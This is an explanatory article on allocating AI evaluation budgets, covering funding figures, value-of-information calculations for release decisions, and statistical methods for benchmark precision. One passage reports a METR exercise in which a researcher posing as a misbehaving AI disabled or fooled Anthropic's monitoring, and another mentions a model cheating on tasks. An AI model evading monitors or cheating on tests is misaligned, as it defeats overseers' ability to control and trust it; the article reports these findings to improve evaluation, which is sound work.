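# Dividing AI evaluation effort between better benchmarks and the questions decision-makers need answered

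## The choice evaluators face and how they now spend

AI evaluation is the organised testing of what AI systems can do, what they tend to do, and what happens when people use them. Companies test their own models, governments and nonprofits test them from outside, and the results inform decisions about releasing, buying or regulating models. Testers rarely have enough money, time or experts to run every test people want, so they often have to choose between improving existing tests and working on a question that somebody has to settle soon.

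A team at an AI company might have a fixed budget and six weeks before the company plans to release a new model. The company will release it as an agent, meaning that a program lets the model run commands, browse the web and act on the results. The team already owns a test of 150 programming and hacking tasks for agents. It could run the whole test ten more times and pay engineers to repair the tasks with faulty scoring, which would give a more reliable score. It could build twenty new tasks that would each take a skilled person several days to complete, set in a network as messy as a real company's. The score would then better reflect how much the model could help an actual intruder. Or the team could leave the old test alone and hire people to attack the filters meant to stop the model from helping with break-ins, to learn whether those filters still work after a day or a week of attempts.

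The money is enough to do one of these projects properly. If the release manager already assumes that the model is good at hacking and will release it only if the filters hold, neither of the first two projects will change what she does in week six. But if the company puts strong filters only on models above a certain skill level, and the old score is right at that level, the reruns may matter more than anything else on the list. The team can't tell which project to fund by looking at the tests alone.

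### The terms

An *evaluation* is any organised test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. All three projects count, including the attack on the filters. The narrower term *benchmark* means a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run on many systems to compare their scores. The team's 150 tasks are a benchmark. So is Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of software tasks that METR (2026), a research nonprofit in California, began running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a pre-release evaluation. An *item* is a single task or question in a benchmark, such as "fix this bug so that the hidden checks pass".

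The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can score quite differently in different harnesses. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its own Codex harness. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model to show its full ability by trying several prompts, allowing more attempts or providing better tools. OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably one that doesn't refuse requests. This helps with elicitation because when a model refuses a hacking task, testers don't learn whether it could do it.

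*Fidelity* is how closely a benchmark score reflects the ability it stands for, and it consists of precision and realism. *Precision* is how little the score would change if testers repeated the test or drew a new sample of tasks. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR put it at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but this estimate has low precision. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed to its confidence interval, which runs from 5 hours to 66. *Realism* is how closely the test conditions resemble those in which people will use or misuse the system. Lee complained that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while workplace tasks depend on other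 tasks and other people, and their goals may shift halfway through.

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) borrows an example from psychology, in which some unhappy people will report high life satisfaction because they want to look content. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. More runs wouldn't settle whether a success achieved by cheating should count.

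A *decision-relevant question* has at least one possible answer that would change what a named decision-maker does. For example, "Can someone with ordinary skills get past the filters in a day?" is relevant to a release manager if she would delay the release when the answer is yes, but not if she would release either way, however good the answer is.

### Who decides, and what

Developers decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Regulators and other officials decide what to permit or require, sometimes at short notice. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) summarizes press reports that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. One reported reason for the delay was to give the government time to finish its own testing framework.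 Hashim thought it right that the government acted at all, but noted that it had no defined standards or benchmarks for what makes a model safe to release.

Buyers choose between competing models and mostly want a fair comparison on work like their own. Funders choose which research to pay for. Forecasters choose what probabilities to publish about future AI. Companies and ministries plan around these forecasts, so test results can also affect their decisions indirectly.

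These people want different things from a test. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross et al., 2025), a scheme from Meta for documenting evaluations, sorts them by four purposes: developing a model, selecting one, deploying one, and research. Engineers developing a model want fast tests with detailed error reports and care less about the absolute score. People selecting a model need standard conditions and clear differences. For deployment, operators and regulators need wide coverage of failures, especially rare and serious ones. Researchers want construct validity and results that others can reproduce. One evaluation may serve several purposes, but Bordes and colleagues note that the design priorities often conflict.

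### What is known about the money

Very little of the public information on evaluation breaks spending down by purpose. There are decent figures on who has money, and some on what funders asked applicants to do with it.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to develop an evaluation: a government does the work itself, a government works with contractors, a third party does it on a grant, or an AI company does it directly. The largest known government body doing the work itself is the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation that tests leading models before and after release. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. An opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, calls it the best-funded agency of its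 kind and puts its US equivalent's funding at $10 million a year.

In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, lists the same sum as part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security.

There is no published breakdown of how much the institute spends on improving benchmarks and how much on, say, attacking safeguards. It names research areas such as cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy and human influence but gives no sum or headcount for any of them, and the Treasury gives one figure for testing, research and technical standards combined. Figures are available for two grant schemes. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million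 programme with up to £200,000 per project, and by February 2026 the AI Security Institute and its partners had brought total funding for the Alignment Project, a separate scheme with 60 projects, to £27 million. Both schemes fund security or alignment research broadly, so their totals don't show the split either.

METR is much smaller. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says that a philanthropic initiative raised about $38 million that year for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, with about $17 million going to METR. A third-party profile, Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, gives an operating budget of around $8.2 million for 2025, though this figure deserves some caution because Impala also places the headquarters in Covina, while Lee places METR in Berkeley. The sums have since grown a lot. Business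 Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports commitments of around $71 million over six months, and a staff of around 35 shortly before. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that the shortage was of talent rather than money, even with salaries of up to $503,000 on offer. If she is right, the main constraint is researchers' time, and designing a new test takes much more of it than rerunning a benchmark.

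METR's *Progress Report* (2025) comes closest to showing a split by purpose. It describes three workstreams: capabilities, the monitoring of AI behaviour, and assessments of risk across the industry. METR told donors that each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, but this was a request and doesn't show what METR then spent. The workstreams also don't match the choice in the opening case, because the capabilities workstream alone includes cleaner items, more lifelike tasks and a question about effects in the world. METR was improving existing tasks, and it was building longer ones because frontier models could already complete many of the old ones. It was also running a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers' work, with around 40 developers, up from 16 in the original study.

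Cash figures also understate METR's resources. It accepts no funding from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free model access from them. The difference is probably greatest for reruns, where model usage is much of the cost.

Anthropic has recently given six METR researchers nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own employees have, so that they can assess its models, safety practices and handling of risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. If METR still has about 35 staff, roughly one in six of them are working on a single company's practices.

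Grants show the purposes most clearly, because a funder has to spell out what it will pay for. Open Philanthropy's first call, which opened in late 2023, asked for benchmarks that measure how close agents are to performing consequential real-world tasks. It offered $0.3 million to $3 million per project and closed in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. Open Philanthropy most wanted benchmarks with construct validity, at least some tasks with large consequences, and scores that would rise gradually as models improved. It ruled out randomised trials with people and tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests under attack, which is the third project in the opening case.

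Sceptics and worried experts in a forecasting tournament had made the same predictions for older benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but still disagreed about the danger. Scores on those tests therefore couldn't change either side's mind. Open Philanthropy hoped its call would produce benchmarks on which a high score would make a sceptic more open to the possibility of extreme risks and a low score would reassure someone worried, so that policymakers could work from a firmer consensus.

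Open Philanthropy's companion call, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, covered much of what the benchmark call left out. It closed in May 2024 after funding $2 million of work, including a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. The benchmarks got more than twelve times as much. Some of that gap may reflect cost, since a benchmark for agents needs engineers and a lot of model usage, while an expert panel needs much less of either. The two calls still offer one of the few direct comparisons between the two kinds of spending.

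The second call, with an April 2025 deadline, was broader. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant for harder benchmarks relevant to global catastrophe, for the science of evaluation (how abilities grow with scale and relate to one another), and for better access for outside testers. New benchmarks had to be extremely difficult, ideally taking a world-class expert several days, and able to show that a serious risk is present as well as to rule one out. One reader replied that no decision could rest on benchmarks like those the funder praised. Other funders have since made calls of similar size that are less closely tied to testing. For example, Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another for research on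 understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI.

Investors have put large sums into comparing models. LMArena (2026), which ranks models on user feedback, raised $150 million in January 2026, about twice METR's $71 million. It sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. The largest gap in the sums above is what AI companies spend on testing their own models, for which there seems to be no public figure.

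### When precision, realism and relevance part ways

Sometimes one project improves all three. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide partly because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few tasks that could show the upper limit of its ability. Longer and harder tasks would narrow the interval and could make the test more like real projects. If a developer had promised stronger security for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, the narrower interval might also settle whether the promise applies.

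A realistic task may still not help with a particular decision. An example task in Open Philanthropy's first call has an agent prepare a nice meal for four, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and with two hours' preparation, ordering the ingredients and hiring human help. The task is very realistic, and the result might teach a job market forecaster something, but it wouldn't help a release manager worried about break-ins.

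A crude test can still answer a decision-maker's question. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and information from the companies. It also ran a much rougher test, described in its *Progress Report* (2026). One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. With one person standing in for the model and no error bars, the test can't show how often a real model would succeed. But it showed anyone deciding whether to rely on those monitors that a determined attacker could beat them. METR also found that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which gives Anthropic a fairly specific next step.

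## How to calculate what a test result is worth to a decision

METR's rough test of Anthropic's monitors was useful because Anthropic could act on the findings. Decision theorists measure this kind of usefulness by the *value of information*, which is the expected improvement in a decision from seeing a test result before acting. Evaluators can estimate it before they run a test, while they can still choose a different one.

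### The formula

Suppose a decision-maker can take several actions, and how badly each turns out depends on facts she doesn't know. The *expected loss* of an action is the average of the losses it could bring, counting the more probable ones more heavily. If she has to act now, she picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If she sees a test result first, she can pick a different action for each possible result. The value of the test is the difference between the two:

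value of a test = (lowest expected loss if she acts now) − (average, over the possible results, of the lowest expected loss given each result)

In symbols, with *a* for the action, *s* for the unknown facts, *L* for the loss and *t* for the test result:

V = min_a E[L(a, s)] − E_t[ min_a E[L(a, s) | t] ]

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) traces the formal study of this idea back at least to the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if it allows expected losses at least as low, whatever the available actions and losses. The definition ranks tests but doesn't measure how much they are worth. Xu credits Dennis Lindley, Morris DeGroot and Ronald Howard, among others, with developing the idea further.

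Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) showed how to calculate what a test is worth in practical problems. For each result the test might give, the analyst updates the probabilities and finds the best action. She then averages the losses from those actions over all the possible results. The test's net gain is the reduction in loss compared with acting now, minus the cost of the test, and the best test is the one with the largest net gain. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that most statisticians paid lip service to consequences and treated the numbers .05 and .95 with a superstitious awe. A benchmark team that reruns a suite until a difference passes the 5% mark treats that threshold in much the same way.

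They also imagined an ideal experiment that reveals the truth without error. The value of this *perfect information* (Howard also called it clairvoyance) is the most that any test of the question could be worth. Real tests give *imperfect information*, which is usually worth less. Raiffa and Schlaifer advised starting with the ideal experiment because the calculation needs no details of any real test and gives a ceiling on what to spend. The ceiling often drops sharply after even a very small test, because little avoidable loss may remain.

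If the best action is the same after every possible result, the two terms in the formula are equal and the test is worth nothing to that decision.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) applied this reasoning to explanations of AI predictions, which researchers often judge by properties such as how faithfully they describe the model. Before looking at any particular explanation, they calculated how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from all the available information about each case. In their example, where a physician decides whether to order a biopsy, the gain was about 0.12 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. That is roughly a quarter of the score the physician could expect without the information. If the gain had been close to zero, no explanation could have helped much, however faithful it was.

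### A release decision worked through

In this invented example, a release manager has a new model that is dangerous with probability *p*. Her safeguards would fail with probability 0.25, and whether they fail is independent of whether the model is dangerous. She has three options:

- Plain release loses 100 if the model is dangerous and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 100*p*.
- Release with safeguards costs 5, plus 100 if the model is dangerous and the safeguards fail. Its expected loss is 5 + 25*p*.
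- Delay costs 20 in every case.

The units could be millions of pounds. The expected losses at two values of *p* are:

| Action | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain release | 20 | 90 |
| Release with safeguards | 10 | 27.5 |
| Delay | 20 | 20 |

At *p* = 0.2 she should release with safeguards and expect to lose 10. At *p* = 0.9 she should delay and lose 20.

Suppose she could learn for certain whether the model is dangerous. If it isn't, she releases it without safeguards and loses nothing. If it is, she delays and loses 20, because her expected loss from releasing with safeguards would be 30. At *p* = 0.2 her expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, down from 10, so perfect knowledge of capability is worth 6. At *p* = 0.9 it is 0.9 × 20 = 18, down from 20, so the knowledge is worth only 2. It is worth less here because she would have delayed anyway, and there is only a one in ten chance of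 learning that she doesn't need to.

Suppose instead that she could learn for certain whether the safeguards would hold. There is a 0.75 probability that they would, in which case she uses them and loses 5. If they would fail, her best option gives a loss of 20 at either value of *p*. Her expected loss is therefore 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.75, an improvement of 1.25 at *p* = 0.2 and of 11.25 at *p* = 0.9.

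The two questions are worth the same when *p* is about 0.44. Below that, she gains more from learning about the model, and above it, from learning about the safeguards. Knowing the model's capability is worth the most, 8, at *p* = 0.6, because safeguarded release and delay have the same expected loss there, so a small change in her beliefs can change her decision. This peak is above *p* = 0.5, where she is least sure about the model.

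### Two imperfect capability tests

No real test gives certainty. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning 90% of dangerous models test positive, and a specificity of 0.6, meaning 60% of harmless models test negative. Test B, a better version, has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.8.

At *p* = 0.2, test A comes out positive half the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). A positive result raises the probability of danger to 0.36. She still releases with safeguards and expects to lose 14. A negative result lowers the probability to 0.04, so she drops the safeguards and expects to lose 4. Her average expected loss with the test is 9, so test A is worth 1.

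Test B comes out positive 35% of the time. The probability of danger then rises to about 0.54, and safeguards are still the best choice, at a loss of about 18.6. After a negative result, the probability falls to about 0.015, and plain release is the best choice, at a loss of about 1.5. The average loss with test B is 7.5, so the test is worth 2.5.

At *p* = 0.9, she would delay if she had no test. A positive result on either test confirms that choice. A negative result on test A lowers the probability to 0.6, where safeguarded release and delay both lose 20. Switching would save nothing, so test A is worth 0. A negative result on test B lowers the probability to 0.36, where releasing with safeguards loses 14, which is 6 less than delay. Test B comes back negative only one time in eight, so it is worth 6 × 1/8 = 0.75.

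| Information | Value at p = 0.2 | Value at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of capability | 6 | 2 |
| Perfect knowledge of the safeguards | 1.25 | 11.25 |
| Test A | 1 | 0 |
| Test B | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Improving test A into test B takes the same work and gives the same error rates in both columns, but the improvement is worth 1.5 when the manager thinks the model is probably harmless and 0.75 when she is fairly sure that it's dangerous. Above *p* = 0.96 even test B is worth nothing, because a negative result would no longer persuade her to release. Answering the safeguards question has meanwhile become nine times as valuable. As the answer to the capability question becomes clearer, a more faithful capability test is worth less, and the budget should move to whatever the decision now depends on.

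Comparing real capability tests with perfect knowledge of safeguards is a little unfair, so suppose a cheap safeguards study is right only 80% of the time, whether the safeguards would fail or hold. At *p* = 0.9 it is worth 5.25, seven times as much as test B. At *p* = 0.2 it is worth nothing, because she would release with safeguards whatever it found. A rough study can therefore be worth more than a good one if it addresses the right question, but an evaluator has to know roughly where *p* lies to tell which question that is.

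The values of separate tests don't always add up, either. At *p* = 0.2, perfect knowledge of both the model and the safeguards is worth 8.25, 1 more than the sum of their separate values. At *p* = 0.9 it is worth about 12.1, about 1.1 less than their sum. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use the same formula to study this effect for AI advice to people such as doctors. They point out that progress on a fixed benchmark is evidence of what an AI signal is worth on its own, while a doctor needs to know what it adds to her own information. The second figure can be many times the first, or close to zero. An evaluator should therefore recalculate the value of the next test after finishing each one.

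The time a test takes counts against its value. A basic theorem in the lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* is that it is strictly better to wait for a result that might change the decision, as long as waiting and testing are free. They are rarely free before a release. If the 20 in the example stands for six weeks of delay, one extra week is a loss of about 3.3, which is more than test B is worth at *p* = 0.2. A test that runs alongside other preparations avoids that delay.

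### When one benchmark serves many decisions

The calculation so far counts only one user of the benchmark, which understates its value. Developers, buyers, officials and forecasters may all use the same published scores. If a better benchmark adds 1 to each of 150 decisions, it adds 150 in total. It is then a better use of money than an equally costly study that adds 60 to a single decision, even though no individual user of the benchmark gains much. With 60 decisions the two projects tie, and with fewer the study is worth more.

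This is a good argument for spending on general benchmarks, and a funder who looks only at the most pressing decision will miss it. But the funder should count only the decisions that the improvement could change, and many of a benchmark's readers may act the same way regardless. Of 150 release managers with losses like those in the example, anyone who puts *p* below about 0.015 or above 0.96 gains nothing from moving to test B. If that describes 100 of them and the other 50 gain 1 each, the total gain is 50, which is less than the study is worth. The study may also have more than one user, since an attack on a type of filter that five companies use could inform five releases.

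A benchmark's value for decisions that nobody has foreseen is harder to estimate. For example, few evaluators planning their work in mid-2025 would have anticipated the White House's decision on GPT-5.6 a year later.

Blackwell's ordering gives this argument some mathematical support. Blackwell (1953) found in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two possible states, such as dangerous and harmless, tests can be compared by their two kinds of error. By his rule, test B is at least as good as test A for every decision that depends on whether the model is dangerous, including decisions nobody has thought of yet.

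QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition that makes it easier to see why. One test is at least as informative as another if adding random noise to its results can reproduce the other's error rates. A decision-maker with test B can match test A's error rates exactly by randomly turning 1 in 15 of B's positive results into negatives and 4 in 15 of its negative results into positives. Since she could always do this and then decide as if she had test A, having test B can't leave her worse off than having test A.

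Not every improvement passes this check. Suppose engineers change test A so that it misses fewer dangerous models but raises more false alarms, giving it a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.5. Two people both start at even odds that a model is dangerous. The first will release it only if the probability of danger falls below 5%. She can use the new test, because a negative result lowers the probability to about 2%, compared with 14% on the old test. The second is an official who will ban the model only if the probability rises above 68%. He can use the old test, because a positive result raises the probability to 69%, compared with 66% on the new test. Neither test is better for everyone, so a team working for unknown future users has to guess which of these people will matter more.

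Tests are harder to rank when there are more than two states. In one of Blackwell's examples with three states, an arbitrarily small change to the weaker test was enough to undo the ranking. Real models have many levels and kinds of ability, so most changes to a benchmark probably help some users and not others.

The calculation should also include an estimate of a benchmark's value to unforeseen decisions, because without one, that value could be used to justify almost any test. Suppose a benchmark adds 1 unit of value to each of 40 known decisions, and the rival study adds 60 to a single decision. To match it, the benchmark needs another 20 from decisions that nobody has listed, such as 50 decisions at 0.4 each. To judge whether that is plausible, an evaluator could look at how often people used last year's scores for something unplanned, and whether that changed what they did.

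### Whose probabilities and whose losses

People who disagree about AI risk will put different values of *p* into the formula. One expert at 0.2 and another at 0.9 can accept every other number in the example and still want to fund different tests. They only need to agree on whether *p* is above or below 0.44, because the choice between perfect knowledge of capability and perfect knowledge of safeguards depends only on that. Raiffa and Schlaifer argued that a responsible decision-maker's probabilities usually rest on a lot of objective evidence, and that writing them down makes the decision less arbitrary. Their argument is more plausible for a manufacturer with years of sales figures than for a developer with a new kind of model.

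The assumption that safeguards fail independently of danger is also doubtful, because a more capable model might be better at getting around them. If dangerous models get around the safeguards half the time instead of a quarter of the time, perfect knowledge of capability at *p* = 0.2 is worth 11 instead of 6.

Losses are at least as hard to estimate. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest converting everything into one unit. In their example, a clinic director choosing between an old drug and a new one counts patients cured. If the new drug has unpleasant side effects, he asks how much higher than the old drug's its cure rate would have to be for him to switch, and subtracts that amount from the new drug's score. He then multiplies by the number of patients the choice affects to get the size of the stakes. A release manager could similarly ask how many weeks of delay she would accept to prevent a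 particular kind of incident. The method assumes that twice the loss is twice as bad, which may not hold for harms large enough to bankrupt a company or kill many people.

The size of the loss from a dangerous release can also determine which test to run. If that loss is 1,000 instead of 100, delay is the best choice even at *p* = 0.2. Perfect knowledge of capability is then worth 16, and perfect knowledge of the safeguards is worth 11.25, up from 1.25. Where people can't agree on the losses, Guo and colleagues propose running the calculation over a class of decision problems. If the same source of information is the most valuable in every problem, nobody has to settle the exact figures, and if the ranking changes, people at least know which figure they disagree about.

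The formula also assumes that people use results well. It never gives a negative value, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore a result that doesn't help, but real people can make worse decisions with more information. In Xu's example, a driver sees a truck braking in the next lane and takes the opportunity to change lanes. She would have been safer not looking, because she didn't consider that the truck might be braking for a car she couldn't see.

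Amin and colleagues show that something similar happens when people treat overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose the release manager who starts at *p* = 0.2 sees a positive result on test B, then another on a second benchmark built from the same tasks. If she treats the second result as independent, her probability of danger rises from 0.54 to 0.85 and she delays, even though releasing with safeguards was still slightly better. Publishing such a second score can do harm unless the testers also explain how much it overlaps with the first.

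The value of a test result also depends on whose losses go into the formula. A developer may bear only part of the harm its model does. Suppose a dangerous release costs the public 100 but the developer only 20, through lawsuits and lost customers, while the costs of safeguards and delay stay the same. At *p* = 0.2, the developer prefers plain release, with an expected loss of 4. It would pay at most 2 for perfect knowledge of capability, and nothing for knowledge of the safeguards, because it wasn't going to use them.

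At *p* = 0.9 the same developer releases with safeguards, although delaying would be better by the public's figures. If it learns that the safeguards don't work, its best option by its own figures is to drop them and release the model anyway. Knowing for certain whether the safeguards work was worth 11.25 when the manager counted the full harm, but when this developer decides, it is worth only 1.25, both to the developer and to the public.

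So a developer that chooses tests based on its own losses can calculate correctly and still test too little from the public's point of view. Outside funding can help where a result would change what the developer does. At *p* = 0.2, a capability test would be worth only 2 to the developer but 14 to the public, because the developer would at least add safeguards if it learned that the model is dangerous. A government or charity could reasonably pay for that test. But paying for the safeguards study at the same *p* would achieve nothing unless someone also changed the developer's incentives, for example by making it liable for more of the harm.

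## Spending on precision: more runs, cleaner items and early stopping

Improving test A into test B was worth 1.5 to the release manager who thought her model was probably harmless. Whether the improvement is worth its cost depends on what makes test A wrong. Part of the error in any score is chance, since the model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and it might have scored higher on a different set of tasks. The rest comes from faults that push the score in the same direction every time, such as a wrong answer key. Testers can reduce chance error by adding runs or items, but they have to find the faults before they can fix them.

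### How chance error shrinks

Suppose a benchmark has *n* items and the testers run a model *k* times on each one. The variance of the mean score is:

variance of the mean = (between-item variance)/*n* + (within-item variance)/(*nk*)

The between-item variance is high when the model nearly always solves some items and nearly always fails others, and the within-item variance is high when its result on the same item changes from run to run. The square root of the total is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar items. The formula assumes the items are a random sample from that supply and the runs don't influence one another.

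On a pass/fail test where the model succeeds half the time on average, the variance between items and the variance within items add up to 0.25. Suppose they are 0.15 and 0.10 respectively, and the benchmark has 50 items.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for similar tasks in general | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, one run each | 50 | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |
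| 50 items, eight runs each | 400 | 5.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 400 items, one run each | 400 | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |

Running each item eight times costs about as much in model usage as running eight times as many items once. But the repeats reduce the standard error for similar tasks by only 1.4 points, while the extra items reduce it by 4.6. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error would still be 5.5 points, because the testers would have results from only 50 tasks.

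The last column is for people who care about one particular set of tasks. For example, a company might have promised to add safeguards to any model that scores above 50% on its own fixed test. That promise doesn't depend on which other tasks the company could have chosen, so repeats are as useful as new items. The team in the opening case could rerun its 150 hacking and programming tasks ten more times. With the same variances, the standard error for general skill would fall from 4.1 points to 3.3, while the standard error for the score on those 150 tasks would fall from 2.6 to 0.8. Before paying for the reruns, the team should find out whether the release manager's rule refers to general skill or to the score on those tasks.

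Repeats also help more when two systems attempt the same items. An item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the between-item variance cancels out when their scores are compared. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop working, calculates how many tasks it would take to distinguish a coding agent from a retrained version. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, testers would need 4,735 tasks with two runs each or 1,184 tasks with eight. Both come to about 9,470 runs, so in this comparison repeating a task helped as much as running a new one.

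If three points is the smallest difference that would change anyone's choice, 132 tasks with eight runs each are enough, which is a ninth of the work. Testers can reduce the work further by reusing recorded runs. The same study used one set of recorded runs to compare rules for when an agent should stop. For one rule, 221 tasks with two runs each would have been enough to detect a one-point difference.

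### What runs and items cost

The best public accounts of testing costs come from agent benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine of these benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation, estimates in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) that eight repeats would bring the total to about $320,000. That figure is $40,000 times eight, and nobody has reported spending it.

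Costs vary widely around the average. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) collected costs from the same leaderboard. The median cost of testing one agent on a set of airline customer service tasks was $22, while the most expensive agent on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, cost $2,829. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. In one of the EvalEval article's examples, an agent scored 40% on a web browsing benchmark at a cost of $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171.

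The leaderboard also includes a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. The median cost of one run through the 50 tasks is $163, so eight runs would cost about $1,300. The full benchmark already has 500 tasks, so testers wouldn't have to pay for new ones to be written. For the same $1,300, they could run 400 different tasks once each. With the variances above, the standard error would be 2.5 points, compared with 5.7 for eight runs of the 50 tasks.

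Writing new benchmark items can be slow. In *PaperBench* (2025), agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The paper estimates that OpenAI's o1 model would use $400 of computing per paper and that an AI judge would cost $66 to grade each attempt. The total for the whole benchmark is $9,320, close to the EvalEval article's figure of about $9,500. Each paper also needs a detailed marking scheme, which takes an expert several full days to write, and the team had trouble training other people to write good ones. If the expert costs $1,000 a day and needs four days, the marking scheme for a new paper costs about as much as eight or nine more attempts at an old one. But testers don't have to pay for the marking scheme again with each model, as they do for the attempts.

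### Running fewer items

If a benchmark has more items than its users need, testers can drop some. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, a large collection of question sets from Stanford that models answer in text without using tools. They found that HELM could rank models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computation. Their method tests every model on a small sample of items, then tests only the models near the top on more.

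These savings came from cutting examples within each type of task. Cutting whole types of task made the ranking much less reliable, for the same reason that 50 items run eight times are worse than 400 items run once. Even the full version of HELM couldn't reliably separate the best model from the second best, so a buyer choosing between those two would have learned little from paying for the full version.

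Agent benchmarks shrink much less. They start with fewer tasks, and an agent's results depend on its harness as well as on the model. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since a task that all agents pass or all fail doesn't help rank them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making the benchmarks about 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller, though the EvalEval article gives the range as 2 to 3.5 times.

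When Ndzomga tested the approach on agents with an unfamiliar harness, the best selection methods still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. They were much worse at predicting each agent's score on the full benchmark, and Ndzomga advises against using the short version for claims about absolute ability. It suits a buyer who wants the better of two agents, but not a release manager who has to know whether a model is above a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised to act. The method also drops the hardest tasks. A buyer can do without them, but a model's first success on one of them may be what the release manager most needs to know about.

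Somebody also has to run five to ten agents on the full benchmark first, to find out which tasks to keep. On one of the eight benchmarks, only four tasks were in the right range.

### Stopping once the estimate is good enough

Testers can also decide during a test how many more runs to make, for example with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software. Inspect's *Early Stopping* suggests skipping the remaining repeats of an item after consistent results, or concentrating on items near the limit of a model's ability. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes optstop, a tool from the same institute that works with Inspect and makes these choices automatically.

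The evaluator first sorts the items into groups, usually one for each combination of model and type of task, and shuffles their order. She also sets a target for precision. In Pilditch's tests the target was a range 5 points wide that should contain the true success rate with 97% probability. During the test, optstop keeps track of uncertainty at two levels:

- For each item, it updates its estimate of the success rate after every run. Once the range is narrow enough, it stops repeating that item.
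- For each group, it combines the results of all the items in a statistical model that treats them as related but not equally hard. An item with few runs can borrow information from the others. Once the group's range is narrow enough, optstop skips everything left in the group.

Some groups would need an impractical number of runs to reach the target. For these, optstop has a stabilisation rule, which fits a line through the most recent widths of the range and stops the runs if the line is almost flat and shows no sign of getting steeper. If a group meets neither rule, it runs to its full planned budget.

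Both rules are risky when success is rare. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed even once. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore makes both the range rule and the stabilisation rule five times stricter, so the range has to shrink to 1 point instead of 5.

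Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item. Three settings used pass/fail questions from MATH (hard mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now quite old. The other six used WritingBench (written work), with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing under different length limits. Every planned run went ahead while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, or 81% on average. Scores from the runs up to the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

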